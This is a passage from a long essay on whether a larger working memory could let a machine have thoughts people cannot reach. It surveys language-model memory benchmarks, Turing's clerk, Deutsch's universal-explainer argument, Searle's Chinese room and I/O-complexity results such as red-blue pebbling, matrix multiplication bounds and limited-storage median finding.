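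With lures, attention usually went to the wrong place, because it followed the same letter wherever that letter was. The model's running vector still contained the earlier letter's position, which was enough to reject the lure, but this information barely affected the model's answers. Gong trained a simple classifier to tell lures from matches using only that vector, and at N = 2 it correctly identified 95% of the lures that the models had mistaken for matches.

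Gong confirmed this by altering the models as they worked. Sharpening the main attention mechanisms, so that they put more weight on their favourite letter, raised d′ by a median of only 0.05. Blurring the identity of all the other letters, while leaving the right one intact, raised it by 0.60. After this treatment, the largest model did better at 3-back (3.38) than it normally did at 2-back (2.42). (The treatment isn't a practical remedy, since whoever applies it has to know in advance which letter is the right one.)

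Interference is also the explanation Oberauer and colleagues favour for the human limit. But Gong's models were small and fairly old (GPT-2 dates from 2019, Pythia from 2023 and Qwen2.5 from 2024), so we can't infer from the results how well a leading model of late 2026 would do. The results do show that a system can have every item in its context window, find the right one, and still fail to use it.

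### Old values and running totals

An earlier study, *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025), found similar interference in larger models. Suppose a nurse records a patient's blood pressure as 120, then 128, then 125, and someone asks for the latest value. The answer is easy to find because it comes last. Wang and Sun gave models a similar stream of updates, but with words instead of readings and for 46 categories at once. They used between three and 400 words per category and asked for the last word in each.

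Accuracy fell by roughly the same amount each time the number of updates doubled. Most wrong answers were earlier values from the same category. Accuracy still fell when Wang and Sun kept the text the same length and increased only the interference. It fell less in larger models, but the length of a model's context window made no significant difference. Telling models to forget the earlier values barely helped.

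Wang and Sun contrast this with experiments in which extra interference eventually stops making people's memory worse. The contrast concerns only the shape of the decline. At 400 updates for each of 46 categories, the stream contains 18,400 words, and hardly anyone could recall all 46 final values without notes. But a person with the text on screen could eventually find them all by scrolling up from the end.

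Finding the last value is retrieval, but many tasks also require a running calculation. *WMIP* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models problems in which three people gain, lose or give each other points. For example, if Leo starts with 15 points, receives 2 from Carol, and then loses 2 and another 3, he ends with 12. The whole problem stayed in the context window, but the models had to reply with only the final number, so they couldn't write out their working.

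The models got 84.9% of single additions and subtractions right, but only 31.7% of problems with three to seven updates. With 50 or more updates, no model got more than 10% right. When Hou and colleagues asked for written steps on the shorter problems, accuracy rose to 88.0%, and 12 of the 18 models got every one of them right. The averages hide large differences, as these five models show:

| Model | One update | Three to seven updates | Three to seven, with written steps |
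|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 52% | 100% |
| Falcon3-10B | 99% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 64% | 0% | 32% |

Some of the low scores have nothing to do with memory. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got none of the longer problems right because every answer ran past the 16-token limit. None of the models had a reasoning mode switched on, so their scores don't reflect how people normally use them.

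In a separate experiment, Hou and colleagues asked models for the final scores of one, two or four people. Average accuracy fell only from 28.6% for one person to 23.3% for four, and GPT-5.2 got everything right. Having to work out a total seems to have lowered accuracy more than having to report several. But the number of updates also varied between these conditions, so the experiment doesn't cleanly measure how many totals a model can keep.

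### Near-perfect scores on human memory tests

Language models easily beat people on most ordinary memory tests. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (Wang, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 people with nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on ten such tests. In the digit-span test, people could repeat an average of 6.88 digits, while every model could repeat 20. The models also scored near the maximum on all the other tests, which included remembering who lived in which city after several moves, finding routes on a map, and working out how to make objects from recipes.

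Wang and colleagues wanted models that forget as people do, so that a company could, for example, test teaching materials on simulated students. They found this surprisingly hard. Telling the models to act like human participants made no difference to their digit spans. Reminding them that people have limited memories made a few models more humanlike on that test, but the effects varied from task to task.

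Under a stricter limit, the models read the material, saved notes under at most four headings, and then answered using only the notes. This brought their scores much closer to people's, especially on working-memory tests such as digit span and N-back. But each note could be a summary of any length, so the restriction limited the number of notes but not how much they contained. The models also didn't always forget the same kinds of things as people.

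These results seem to contradict Gong's, since N-back was one of the ten tests. But Wang and colleagues tested only up to 3-back, and most of their models were newer. Gong also made the models choose immediately between "match" and "no match", so they could not reason in writing first.

More importantly, the tests differed for people and models. People had to remember the digits after they disappeared, while the models still had them in the context window. A person with the list on paper could also repeat 20 digits. The near-perfect scores show that models store and retrieve text far better than people do. They are weaker evidence that models can relate more items in one step than people can, even on the map and recipe tests, because a model can look up each connection as it needs it.

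### Design or training

If the design of language models causes these failures, more training won't remove them and engineers will need a different design. Gong's most useful evidence on this comes from very small networks trained only on the N-back task. A network with one attention layer got worse as N increased. The task requires checking whether two letters are the same, but the layer averages their vectors, and a simple readout of that average can't determine whether they matched.

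Adding a second layer removed the decline. The first layer can copy the earlier letter next to the current one, and the second can compare them. With a suitable way of marking positions, such networks did the task almost perfectly, with a d′ between 6.4 and 7.2 at every N from 1 to 6, far above the large pretrained models. A single network could also learn every value of N. The pretrained models had the same basic design and between six and 48 layers, so a lack of layers can't explain why they did worse. Training on ordinary text didn't teach them to do the task well.

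The specialised networks may have had an easier task because they used their codes for letters for only one purpose, whereas a language model uses the same codes for spelling, names, abbreviations and much else. Frankland, Webb and Cohen argued that reusing codes in this way causes interference in a mind. Gong didn't test that explanation, but the interference persisted in larger models, which benefited more than smaller ones when the other letters were blurred.

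Design probably matters more for running totals. A model has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of steps in a row before it has to write something down. But this limit can't be the whole explanation, because three updates are far fewer than the layers in a large model, and GPT-5.2 solved nearly all the short problems. The updates can also be added in any order, so a network could in principle combine many of them at the same time. Hou and colleagues point out that we can't tell from the answers alone whether a model keeps a running total or recalculates it at the end.

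Models with the same advertised context window can differ greatly in how well they handle long contexts. Sonnet 4.5 scored 18.5% on the MRCR test, and Opus 4.6 scored 78.3%. The two belong to different model lines, and Anthropic doesn't publish enough detail to separate the effects of size, training and design. Still, such a large gap between models from the same company suggests that a long window doesn't inevitably make a model lose track of similar items.

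The J-space is the hardest case to judge. It appeared during training without anyone designing it, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know how it changes with a model's size. They checked their main results on a few other Claude models, but the list experiments can't show whether a larger model, or one trained to keep many unrelated things in mind, would have room for 60 words instead of six. Wang and Sun's results suggest that a longer context window would not be enough, because it would give the model more to search without making it better at keeping similar items apart.

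## The argument that pen and paper make up for a small memory

Even if a machine could hold thousands of items at once and relate them all, the fourth premise would still fail if a person with pen and paper could reach each of its thoughts in small steps. The best reason to think that a person could comes from the mathematician Alan Turing's *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936). Turing wanted to know what a person can calculate by following rules, and he based his answer on the fact that human memory is "necessarily limited".

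### A clerk with squared paper

Turing imagined a person doing sums. He called this person a computer, which was a job in 1936, but "clerk" is less confusing now. The clerk writes symbols in squares, as in a child's arithmetic book, and Turing simplified the page to one long strip, or tape. The clerk can take in at most B squares at a time, and has to look several times to see more. For example, nobody can see at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number.

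Turing also assumed that the clerk's mind can be in only a finite number of states, because if there were infinitely many, some would be so alike that the clerk would confuse them. He thought this limit hardly restricts what the clerk can calculate, since the clerk can write more on the tape instead of using a more complicated state of mind.

At each step, the clerk either changes one symbol or looks at different squares a short distance away, and may also change state of mind. The symbols in view and the clerk's current state of mind determine the next step.

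One of Turing's examples is a mathematical paper so long that it cites Theorem 157767733443477. To find the right theorem, the reader has to compare its number with others digit by digit, perhaps ticking off the digits in pencil. A mind that could see both 15-digit numbers at once would notice a match immediately. The reader needs 15 comparisons to confirm a match, but gets the same answer without having to think about more than one pair of digits at a time.

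Turing then imagined a clerk who stops after every step, goes away and forgets all about the work. If the clerk ends each step by writing a note saying how to continue, the calculation comes out the same, so the clerk doesn't have to remember anything between steps.

A machine that scans B squares, with one internal setting for each of the clerk's states of mind, can do the clerk's job. Turing's standard machine scans only one square, but it can eventually calculate anything that a machine with a larger B can, whether B is four or four billion. The number of states of mind doesn't matter either, as long as it is finite. A clerk needs 10,000 states to keep four decimal digits in mind, and 10¹⁰⁰⁰ to keep a thousand.

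Turing also described a universal machine, which can do the work of any other machine given a description of that machine on its tape. In 1962 Marvin Minsky found a very simple one, with seven states and four symbols. Its next move never depends on more than about five bits of information, yet with enough tape it can do any calculation that a machine with a vast memory can. Turing's analysis already assumes a small memory, so the fact that people have one is no objection to it.

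A person could imitate even a very large computer by working through its parts in turn, because each part is simple and responds to only a few others. They wouldn't need to write a separate rule for each of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ states, which would be impossible. When such a computer seems to relate a thousand items in one act, its parts are doing a great many small operations.

The clerk can't answer some well-defined questions by any mechanical method. Turing proved that no single method can tell, for every possible machine, whether it will go on printing digits for ever. But this doesn't support the fourth premise, because a machine with more memory can't do it either.

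### Deutsch's universal explainers

Turing was analysing calculation, and the physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, extended the argument to understanding in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). The online discussion *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* reproduces the main passages, including his answer to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replied that if the only obstacles are speed and memory, people can use computers, as they have used pencil and paper for centuries. He quoted a remark he attributed to Einstein: "My pencil and I are more clever than I."

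Deutsch gave a fuller version in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *David Deutsch*. Set out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. With enough time and memory, a human brain can run any program.
2. Any other mind is a physical system, so some program can do what it does.
3. Apart from their programs, therefore, minds can differ only in speed and memory.
4. Tools can give people as much speed and memory as any other mind has.
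5. With enough speed and memory, people can understand anything that another mind can understand.

Deutsch calls people "universal explainers" because he believes the last step. If all five steps are true, a larger working memory can't give a machine any thought that people could never have.

The second step has the most support from physics. In another interview, Naval's *Deutsch Files III*, Deutsch says he proved that if quantum theory is true, so is a physical version of Turing's thesis, under which a universal computer can simulate any physical system, including a brain or a machine with an enormous working memory. But he adds that nobody can prove anything about artificial general intelligence without a theory of what it is. The last step therefore needs a separate argument.

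### Running out of time and making slips

A participant in the online discussion objected that a universal machine needs infinite memory, which people don't have. Another replied that people can make more memory whenever they need it. The reply is right, but only because people can store information on paper. Without paper, a small memory makes some calculations impossible.

For example, suppose a person hears a row of opening brackets followed by a row of closing ones, and has to say whether the two rows are the same length. If the person's mind can be in only 1,000 states, then at least two of the possible rows of 1 to 1,001 opening brackets must leave it in the same state. Say these are the rows of 400 and 700. If 400 closing brackets follow, the person will give the same answer in both cases, and one answer will be wrong. A person with paper can make a mark for each opening bracket and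 cross one off for each closing bracket, however many there are.

Computer scientists have proved more general results of this kind, called hierarchy theorems. *The end of radical concept nativism* (2025) uses them to argue that even if human minds can in principle express every computation, changing their limits could change what people can express in practice. It also reports that the philosopher Jerry Fodor found such practical limits theoretically uninteresting and based his argument on minds with unlimited resources. Fodor's approach is right for the strict conclusion, but the practical conclusion depends on those limits.

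The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* makes a similar distinction between what is computable in theory and in practice. Some computable functions may need more memory than anyone could build from all the atoms in the universe. Deutsch accepts such limits. He told Patel that he didn't literally mean "any" program, since people die, and some travelling-salesman problems (finding the shortest route through a set of cities) would take longer than the age of the universe to solve.

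*Human ≠ AGI* (2020) gives more weight to the human lifespan. It argues that people aren't fully general thinkers, partly because some problems need a large working memory. It suggests estimating how fast an average person could learn something, then showing that even 120 years would be too short, though a computer could learn it in seconds. Such an example would establish a practical difference in kind but not a strict one, because a person who lived long enough could finish.

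People can also share a problem between them or pass it on to the next generation. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) describes accumulated culture as the way people solve problems that exceed one person's time and computing power. Most of science works like this, so even in practice, people can solve problems that would take one person more than a lifetime. But then each person may understand only part of the solution.

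In principle, an ordinary rate of error makes a calculation longer but doesn't put its answer out of reach. Suppose a clerk gets one step in a thousand wrong. Doing each step three times and taking the majority answer reduces the error rate to about three in a million. Repeating that whole procedure three times and taking the majority again, which requires nine attempts per step, reduces it to about three in a hundred billion. With 27 attempts per step, a calculation of a trillion steps would almost certainly contain no errors. This assumes that the clerk compares the answers correctly and that the mistakes are independent. They aren't independent if the clerk has misunderstood a rule, because the same mistake will then occur every time.

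### Finding the method

Turing's universal machine can imitate another machine only if someone writes that machine's description on its tape, and his clerk starts with instructions. A person who wants to reach a machine's thoughts with pen and paper also has to get the method from somewhere, as with the switches and the puzzle about the day of the week.

With unlimited time, people could find many methods by brute force. Turing treated each proof in a standard system of logic as a series of choices between two options. He described a machine that goes through all these proofs one after another, so that it eventually reaches every provable formula. A clerk with a pencil could do the same and would eventually write down any proof that a machine with more memory could discover in that system.

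A proof with 300 such choices is one of about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible series, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. So in practice people need insight to find it, and more working memory might provide that insight. But the strict conclusion allows unlimited time, so it would have to depend on whether a person who came across the proof could understand it, not on how hard the proof is to find.

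### More paper or a larger view

Deutsch treats memory as a single quantity that tools can increase. But Turing's clerk has two limits, the length of the tape and the amount the clerk can take in at once (B). More paper lengthens the tape, which can let the clerk imitate someone with a larger B, but it doesn't change the clerk's own B or possible states of mind.

This ambiguity affects another of Deutsch's claims. He told Patel that an ape's brain could probably run a human mind, although doing so would be immoral, and that the ape's smaller memory wouldn't matter much because people never use all of theirs. His evidence was that he knew how to play the piano and drive a car but was using neither skill in the conversation. But those skills are stored in long-term memory, so his example gives no reason to doubt that a person following a hard argument may well be using all of their working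 memory.

Deutsch could reply that people won't always have to use paper, because the technology that gives a machine a larger working memory could also enlarge theirs. Perhaps it could, but their new thoughts would then be evidence that the extra capacity mattered.

One participant in the online discussion wrote that if someone slowly added better hardware to his brain until it felt like part of him, his future self could come to understand anything. But that future self might be unable to explain it to his present self, just as he couldn't usefully explain to his kindergarten self what group theory implies about semiconductors. The child could have learned every step of the symbol manipulation but would have had no idea why he was doing it.

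*The extended mind*, by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers (1998), offers a way to defend the pen-and-paper argument. It argues that if something outside the head does a job that we would call thinking if it happened inside, it is part of the person's thinking. Its evidence includes the computer game Tetris, where players rotate falling shapes to fit them into gaps. Rotating a shape by 90 degrees with a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while doing it mentally takes about 1,000. Players often use the screen to think, pressing the button just to find out whether a shape fits.

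Clark and Chalmers's best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, who has an ordinary memory, recalls the address and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers say that both believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked it up and she recalled it, because Otto's notebook plays the same part in his life as Inga's memory does in hers. Otto always has the notebook with him, can easily find what he needs, and trusts what he reads.

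An obvious objection is that Inga's brain has a much faster connection to her memory than Otto has to his notebook. Clark and Chalmers reply by imagining Lucy, whose memory is inside her head but has only a slow connection to the rest of her brain. Lucy still believes that the museum is on 53rd Street, so a slow connection doesn't prevent belief.

The reply works for beliefs that people aren't currently thinking about, which are the kind Clark and Chalmers mean. They leave open whether conscious experiences depend only on what is inside the head. The reply works less well for relating many things at once. If Otto's notebook contains a thousand addresses, he may believe all thousand, but he can still compare only a few at a time. Lucy, with her slow connection, would have the same trouble. So the extended mind gives people a vast store of beliefs, much as long-term memory does, but it doesn't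 follow that they can think about a thousand of them at once.

Clark and Chalmers mention people using their fingers as working memory in a tricky calculation, and they imagine a future brain module that provides extra short-term memory. Fingers are external memory that helps with the task at hand, but a person counting on them still has to look at or feel them and can think about only a few numbers at a time. The module might remove that limit, but only by giving the person more working memory, as Deutsch's technology would.

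### A stroke patient's lists

In a comment on an online forum, a person who had recovered from a stroke wrote that it had damaged their working memory. For a time they could manage simple problems, but adding "even a second level of indirection" made a problem impossible to follow. For example, "the key is in the place named on the note in the drawer" has one more level of indirection than "the key is in the drawer". The effect felt highly nonlinear to the writer, because a slightly more complicated problem was far too hard.

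In a similar account, apparently by the same person, the writer could repeat lists of only two or three items, couldn't follow complex arguments, and often forgot halfway through a sentence what it was about. As the writer recovered, the reliability of their memory seemed to improve more than the number of items it could hold.

This is one person's testimony, and people can be wrong about which of their abilities has changed. The writer pointed out that the stroke caused other brain damage, so it isn't clear how much of the trouble came from working memory. The neurological patient mentioned earlier showed that poor recall doesn't always come with such problems.

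About two weeks into recovery, the writer reinvented the idea of making lists and felt "indescribably smarter". This supports Deutsch, because a simple tool made up for some of the lost memory. But for those two weeks the writer hadn't thought of making lists, despite presumably having paper nearby and having seen other people use it.

Another participant thought the account was the strongest argument against Deutsch, since it suggested that a mind with more working memory could be smarter than people for all practical purposes. The account does make that more plausible, but we can't tell from the writer's loss of an ordinary ability what would happen if someone gained an ability that nobody has.

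### Whether people can understand every explanation

Even if people can run every program, they may not be able to understand every explanation. Deutsch himself says that existing computers are already universal in what they can compute, but he doesn't think this alone makes them universal explainers.

He argues against Rees that if something were beyond human understanding and no machine could remedy that, the world would not be explicable, and that believing in such a thing would be like appealing to the supernatural. This inference is hasty, because quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's understanding and the world is no less explicable for that. If a machine could understand something that humans couldn't, the world would still be explicable to the machine.

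Deutsch would answer that people, unlike chimpanzees, have made a "jump to universality". He thinks the ability to explain things in general arrived all at once in humans, and that there are no higher levels for another mind to reach. But he calls parts of this view a guess and a tentative assumption. One of his reasons is that he knows of no plausible argument for separate levels. That reason is weak if people would be bad at imagining a level above their own.

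The view is also hard to test. Patel told Deutsch that 21–24% of American adults score at the lowest level on a literacy survey and can't do things like total a bank deposit slip, and asked whether they could explain quantum computing. Deutsch said that, except in cases such as brain damage, their hardware doesn't prevent them, and that they lack knowledge, a suitable culture, or enough reason to learn. Patel thought it simpler to suppose that some people have less cognitive ability. Deutsch may be right about many of these people, but if he can attribute every failure to understand to missing knowledge, no failure will be evidence against his view.

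*The end of radical concept nativism* suggests a better defence. It proposes that the mind is itself a computation, and that the basic operations of thought can be combined to express anything computable. This is a stronger kind of universality than being able to follow a machine's rules mechanically. If people have it, they could in principle build any concept from concepts they already have. The paper notes that chunking makes this kind of learning possible within a small memory, as when people learn physics through chunks such as speed and acceleration.

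*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes a similar claim about AI systems. The strong version of its "Explanatory Optimism" conjecture is that people could understand these systems if they had enough time, good concise explanations, memory devices and other tools. If it is false, there are "alien concepts", which affect what the machine does but which no human can understand.

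*Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) disagrees, claiming that limited memory and attention can stop people from understanding even relatively easy concepts. Part of its evidence is that more demanding university courses expect more able students. But students study for only a few years, usually with limited help, so differences between them don't show that any concept is permanently beyond all of them. Neither side has established its general claim, and a more useful question is what happens when a person works through one particular long explanation.

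### Getting the answer without having the thought

The Ackermann function is a famous example of a calculation with simple rules and enormous results. It takes two whole numbers:

A(0, n) = n + 1

A(m, 0) = A(m − 1, 1)

A(m, n) = A(m − 1, A(m, n − 1))

The last two rules apply when m and n are above zero. A child who can add and subtract one could follow them. Yet A(4, 2) has 19,729 digits, and A(5, 5) has more digits than there are atoms in the observable universe. A participant in the online discussion of Deutsch wrote that with an infinite notebook and infinite time he could probably compute A(5, 5), but couldn't make sense of the result. He added that people can also understand things they haven't computed. For instance, someone can understand from the rules why the function grows so fast without computing any large values.

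Turing's forgetful clerk makes the same difficulty more obvious. Since the clerk remembers nothing between sessions, a different clerk could do each step, reading a note, changing one symbol and writing the next note. A million clerks working this way could imitate a machine with a vast working memory and reach its answer without any of them having had the machine's thought.

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) used one person for a similar purpose. He imagined himself locked in a room with a large amount of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a set of rules in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese about a story. He matches the symbols by shape, follows the rules and passes back other symbols. The rules are so good that his answers look like those of a native speaker, but he doesn't know that the symbols are answers, or that the story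 is about a man who orders a hamburger.

Searle argued that running a program isn't enough for understanding, whoever or whatever runs it. According to the best-known objection, the systems reply, the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese, but he is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the stored symbols, and the scratch paper and pencils. On this view, the system as a whole understands the story.

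Searle replied that the man could memorise the rules and the symbols, do every calculation in his head, and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concluded that the system doesn't understand Chinese either, since it is just a part of the man.

Some defenders of the systems reply say that the man now contains two barely connected subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle thought the two weren't remotely alike, because the English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle comes after which. But he also argued that the system doesn't understand Chinese because the man doesn't, and that argument is weak, since a part can have a property that the whole lacks. If a program can produce understanding at all, it might produce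 some in the man's head that he can't access.

Searle and his critics agree that the man in the Chinese room doesn't understand Chinese. If a person follows the program of a mind with a larger working memory, Searle's view implies that this produces no understanding. According to the systems reply, the understanding belongs to the person and the paper together. On either view, the person doesn't have the other mind's thought. Memorising everything doesn't help, because the man then has an enormous long-term memory but still takes the symbols a few at a time.

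But Searle's view doesn't much help someone defending the fourth premise. If he is right, a machine that only runs a program understands nothing, however much it can hold, so it can't understand things that people can't. Only a larger brain, or a machine with the same causal powers as a brain, could have new thoughts. Anyone who argues that a digital machine could have them has to accept the systems reply's claim that running the right program can produce understanding.

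The man in the room is also at a disadvantage because, unlike most people who work in steps, he hasn't been told what the symbols mean. A child can learn long multiplication in the same way, shifting the second row to the left because the teacher says so. When the teacher explains that the 3 in 36 means thirty, the child can understand why the row moves, even though the steps are the same. As a participant in the online discussion said of Einstein, what mattered was that he took the important results from the paper back into his head and could reason further with them.

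Searle's example shows only that following the steps isn't enough by itself for understanding. It leaves open whether understanding can be built up in small steps. The pen-and-paper argument is much stronger when each step comes with an explanation that fits in human working memory, though a person may still understand every step of an argument without understanding the whole.

The argument rules out a strict difference in kind where only the answer matters, because a person with unlimited time, paper and care could produce any result that a digital machine with a larger working memory could. It does not rule out a practical difference in kind, which depends largely on how many extra steps the person would need. Deutsch's exceptions for death and impossibly long calculations allow for such a difference. A strict difference also remains possible if some thoughts require a mind to hold all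 their parts at once.

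## How many extra steps a small memory costs

With enough time and paper, a person can get any answer a digital computer can, but a small working memory may make the work much longer. Computer scientists have measured the extra work for many tasks by proving that every method needs at least a certain number of steps or places in memory. Depending on the task, a larger memory can save almost all of the work or none of it.

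### Red and blue pebbles

The closest mathematical model of a person with pencil and paper is a computer with a small fast memory and an unlimited slow one. The computer can calculate only with numbers in its fast memory, and has to copy in anything else first. Hong and Kung (1981), in *I/O Complexity*, turned this into a game for one player. The player draws the calculation as a diagram, with a dot for each number and arrows from the numbers that go into it. A red pebble on a dot means that the number is in fast memory, and a blue pebble means that it is in slow memory. At the start there are blue pebbles on all the inputs. The player has to get blue pebbles onto all the results, using four moves:

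1. Read: put a red pebble on a dot that has a blue one.
2. Write: put a blue pebble on a dot that has a red one.
3. Calculate: put a red pebble on a dot if every number that goes directly into it has a red pebble.
4. Forget: remove any pebble.

The player can have at most M red pebbles on the diagram at a time, but any number of blue ones. The score is the number of transfers (reads and writes), and calculations don't count toward it.

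To calculate (3 + 5) × (2 + 4), a player with four red pebbles reads 3 and 5, calculates 8, and forgets the 3 and the 5. The player then reads 2 and 4, calculates 6, multiplies to get 48 and writes it down, for a total of five transfers. A player with only three red pebbles needs all of them for 2, 4 and 6, and so has to write down the 8 first and read it back later, which raises the total to seven.

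### What 10,000 places would save

A small memory adds many more steps when a calculation uses the same numbers many times. Suppose 100 shops each order some amount of each of 100 goods, and 100 suppliers each quote a price for every good. One grid lists the amounts and another lists the prices. There are 10,000 bills to work out, one for each shop and supplier. Each bill multiplies amount by price for 100 goods and adds the results, so there are a million multiplications in all. Mathematicians call this multiplying two matrices.

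A larger memory helps because the person can use each number more times before forgetting it. Someone with room for nine running totals (three shops by three suppliers) can read six numbers for one good, three amounts and three prices, and do nine multiplications to update all the totals. Someone with room for all 10,000 totals can read 200 numbers, 100 amounts and 100 prices, and do 10,000 multiplications.

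Hong and Kung proved that any plan for multiplying two n-by-n grids by the ordinary method needs at least on the order of n³/√M transfers, where M is the number of places in fast memory. For n = 100, ignoring constants, that is about 500,000 transfers with four places and about 10,000 with 10,000 places. But the person has to read all 20,000 amounts and prices at least once, so the larger memory needs at least 20,000 transfers. At ten seconds per transfer, the work takes 58 days with the small memory and a little over two with the large one.

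*A Tight I/O Lower Bound for Matrix Multiplication* (Smith, Lowery and colleagues, 2017) shows that the missing constant is 2, so a person with four places needs about a million transfers, or 116 days. The proof uses a fact from geometry about how many multiplications a given set of numbers allows. For example, with four amounts, four prices and four totals available, a person can do at most √(4 × 4 × 4) = 8 of the multiplications.

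Here, holding more items saves steps by itself, as a practical difference in kind would require, but it saves only transfers. Both people still have to do a million multiplications. If each multiplication also takes ten seconds, the larger memory cuts the total from about 231 days to about 118. At that rate, in 70 years without sleep, the person with four places could finish grids up to about 480 by 480, and the person with 10,000 places could finish grids up to about 600 by 600. If the multiplications took no time, those limits would rise to about 600 by 600 and 2,200 by 2,200. A large memory therefore helps a mind much more if it already calculates quickly.

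### Tasks that gain less

Hong and Kung compared several calculations by how quickly the saving in transfers grows with the size of the fast memory. Going from 4 places to 10,000 would have these effects, ignoring constants:

| Task | Saving grows with | Transfers fall by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying a grid by a single column of numbers | M | 2,500 |
| Multiplying two grids | √M | 50 |
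| Fast Fourier transform (used to find the pitches in a sound) | log M | about 7 |
| A winding grid of calculations with more than 10,000 rows | nothing | 1 |

(The factor of 2,500 assumes that the person can work out the grid's entries when they need them and doesn't have to read them.)

*The Input/Output Complexity of Sorting and Related Problems* (Aggarwal and Vitter, 1988) proved that a larger memory also speeds up sorting by only a logarithmic factor. One of its examples is a bank that sorts the day's cheques by account number every night. Suppose a clerk has a million cheques and merges small sorted piles into larger ones. The clerk keeps the top cheque of each pile in mind, moves the lowest to the new pile, and looks at the next cheque in the pile it came from. With room for four cheques in mind, the clerk can merge four piles at a time, so each round makes the piles four times as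 long, and ten rounds are enough (4¹⁰ is 1,048,576). With room for 10,000, two rounds are enough.

Each round takes two million transfers, a read and a write for every cheque. At ten seconds per transfer, ten rounds take a little over six years and two rounds take about 15 months. This fivefold reduction is useful, but small for a memory 2,500 times as large.

### The median without paper

A small memory adds many more steps for a person who can't write anything down. Suppose someone reads out a million different numbers and the listener has to find the median (here, the 500,000th highest). Munro and Paterson (1980), in *Selection and Sorting with Limited Storage*, studied how much the listener has to remember if they can compare only numbers they are holding in memory.

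If the listener hears the list only once, they need 500,001 places. Halfway through, they have heard 500,000 numbers and must remember them all, because any of them could still be the median. The highest will be the median if almost all the remaining numbers are higher, and the lowest will be the median if they are all lower.

Hearing the list again helps enormously. With P passes through N numbers, the listener needs roughly the Pth root of N, which is about 1,000 places for two passes and about 100 for three. During one pass, the listener keeps a sample of numbers spread over the whole range and uses it to pick two numbers that must lie on either side of the median. In the next pass, they ignore everything outside that gap, apart from counting how many numbers are higher. (These figures leave out logarithmic factors, which matter here. Munro and Paterson's method needs about 20 times as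 many places for two passes and about 50 times as many for three, again ignoring constants.)

With only four places, the listener needs at least seven passes, because no method is guaranteed to cut the number of candidates by more than a factor of seven per pass. Munro and Paterson's practical method for very small memories takes far longer. The listener finds the two highest numbers on the first pass, the next two on the second, and so on down to the middle. That takes 250,000 passes, or about 8,000 years at one number per second.

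A listener who is allowed to make up numbers can finish in about ten months instead of 8,000 years, if all the numbers are whole and below 100 million. The listener guesses 50 million and counts how many numbers are at least that high. If the count is 500,000 or more, the median is in the upper half of the range, and otherwise it is in the lower half. Halving the range 27 times leaves one number, and the listener has to remember only the two ends of the range and a count. A mind with 500,001 places could still finish sooner, in 12 days. But the gap between 12 days and 8,000 years, which looks like a practical difference in kind, may be due more to the method than to the size of the memory.

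### Saying that there are five of something

In logic, limiting the number of variables can make some statements impossible to express. A variable such as x or y stands for one thing at a time, so a speaker with k variables can refer to at most k things at once. With two variables, a speaker can state that there are at least two things by saying "There is an x and there is a y, and x is not y." But if the things have no order or other relations between them, the speaker can't state that there are at least three. In general, k variables are too few to state that a set of such things has k + 1 members.

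The textbook chapter *Ehrenfeucht-Fraïssé Games* proves results like this with a game between two players, Samson and Delilah. Suppose they have a bag of four coins, a bag of five, and four pairs of matching pebbles. Samson puts a pebble on a coin in either bag, and Delilah puts its partner on a coin in the other. Samson wins if the pebbles ever show a difference between the bags, such as two pebbles on different coins in one bag whose partners share a coin in the other. He can move pebbles as often as he likes, but Delilah can always find a free coin when she needs one, because at most three other pairs are in use. With a fifth pair, Samson can cover all five coins in the larger bag, and Delilah runs out of coins. A statement with k variables can be true of one bag and false of the other only if Samson can win with k pairs of pebbles.

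If the coins are in a row, two variables are enough. *Order-Invariance in the Two-Variable Fragment of First-Order Logic* (Grange, 2022) gives a formula that amounts to "there is an x to the left of some y, and there is an x to the right of that y." The second x is a new coin. Once the speaker has reached y, they no longer need the first coin, so they can reuse its name. They can keep doing this along a row of any length. Order also let the speaker keep track of any number of switches with one word, "odd" or "even". In an unordered set, saying whether the number of members is odd takes more variables as the set grows.

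Another way around the limit is to add a symbol for a new concept, which works like a chunk. If the language has a symbol for "there are at least seven", one variable is enough to say that there are seven coins.

Relations are harder to handle this way. Saying that five people all know one another takes five variables if the people aren't in any order. According to *FO = FO3 for linear orders with monotone binary relations* (2019), Benjamin Rossman proved that even when a network's points are ordered, no fixed number of variables is enough to express every statement of first-order logic.

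Rossman's theorem comes close to the fourth premise, because some statements require naming more things at once than a given speaker can. But the theorem is about what a speaker can express in a single formula, and a person can find the answer without expressing the question that way. With paper, they can write down five names and check the ten pairs one at a time.

Three variables are enough to say that a network has a route of at most 1,024 steps between two points. The speaker can describe the route as having a halfway point, with at most 512 steps on each side. Each half has its own halfway point, and so on, ten levels deep. At every level, the speaker can reuse a variable that is no longer needed. Two variables are not enough, so the step from two to three matters here, as it did in Peirce's account of relations.

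A statement can sometimes be written with fewer variables, but it may then be much longer. *The succinctness of first-order logic on linear orders* shows that some properties of ordered sets need exponentially longer formulas with three variables than with four, so adding a fixed amount to the four-variable formula can multiply the length of the three-variable one. One extra variable can therefore determine whether a person could finish reading the statement in a lifetime.

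### Short proofs on a large blackboard

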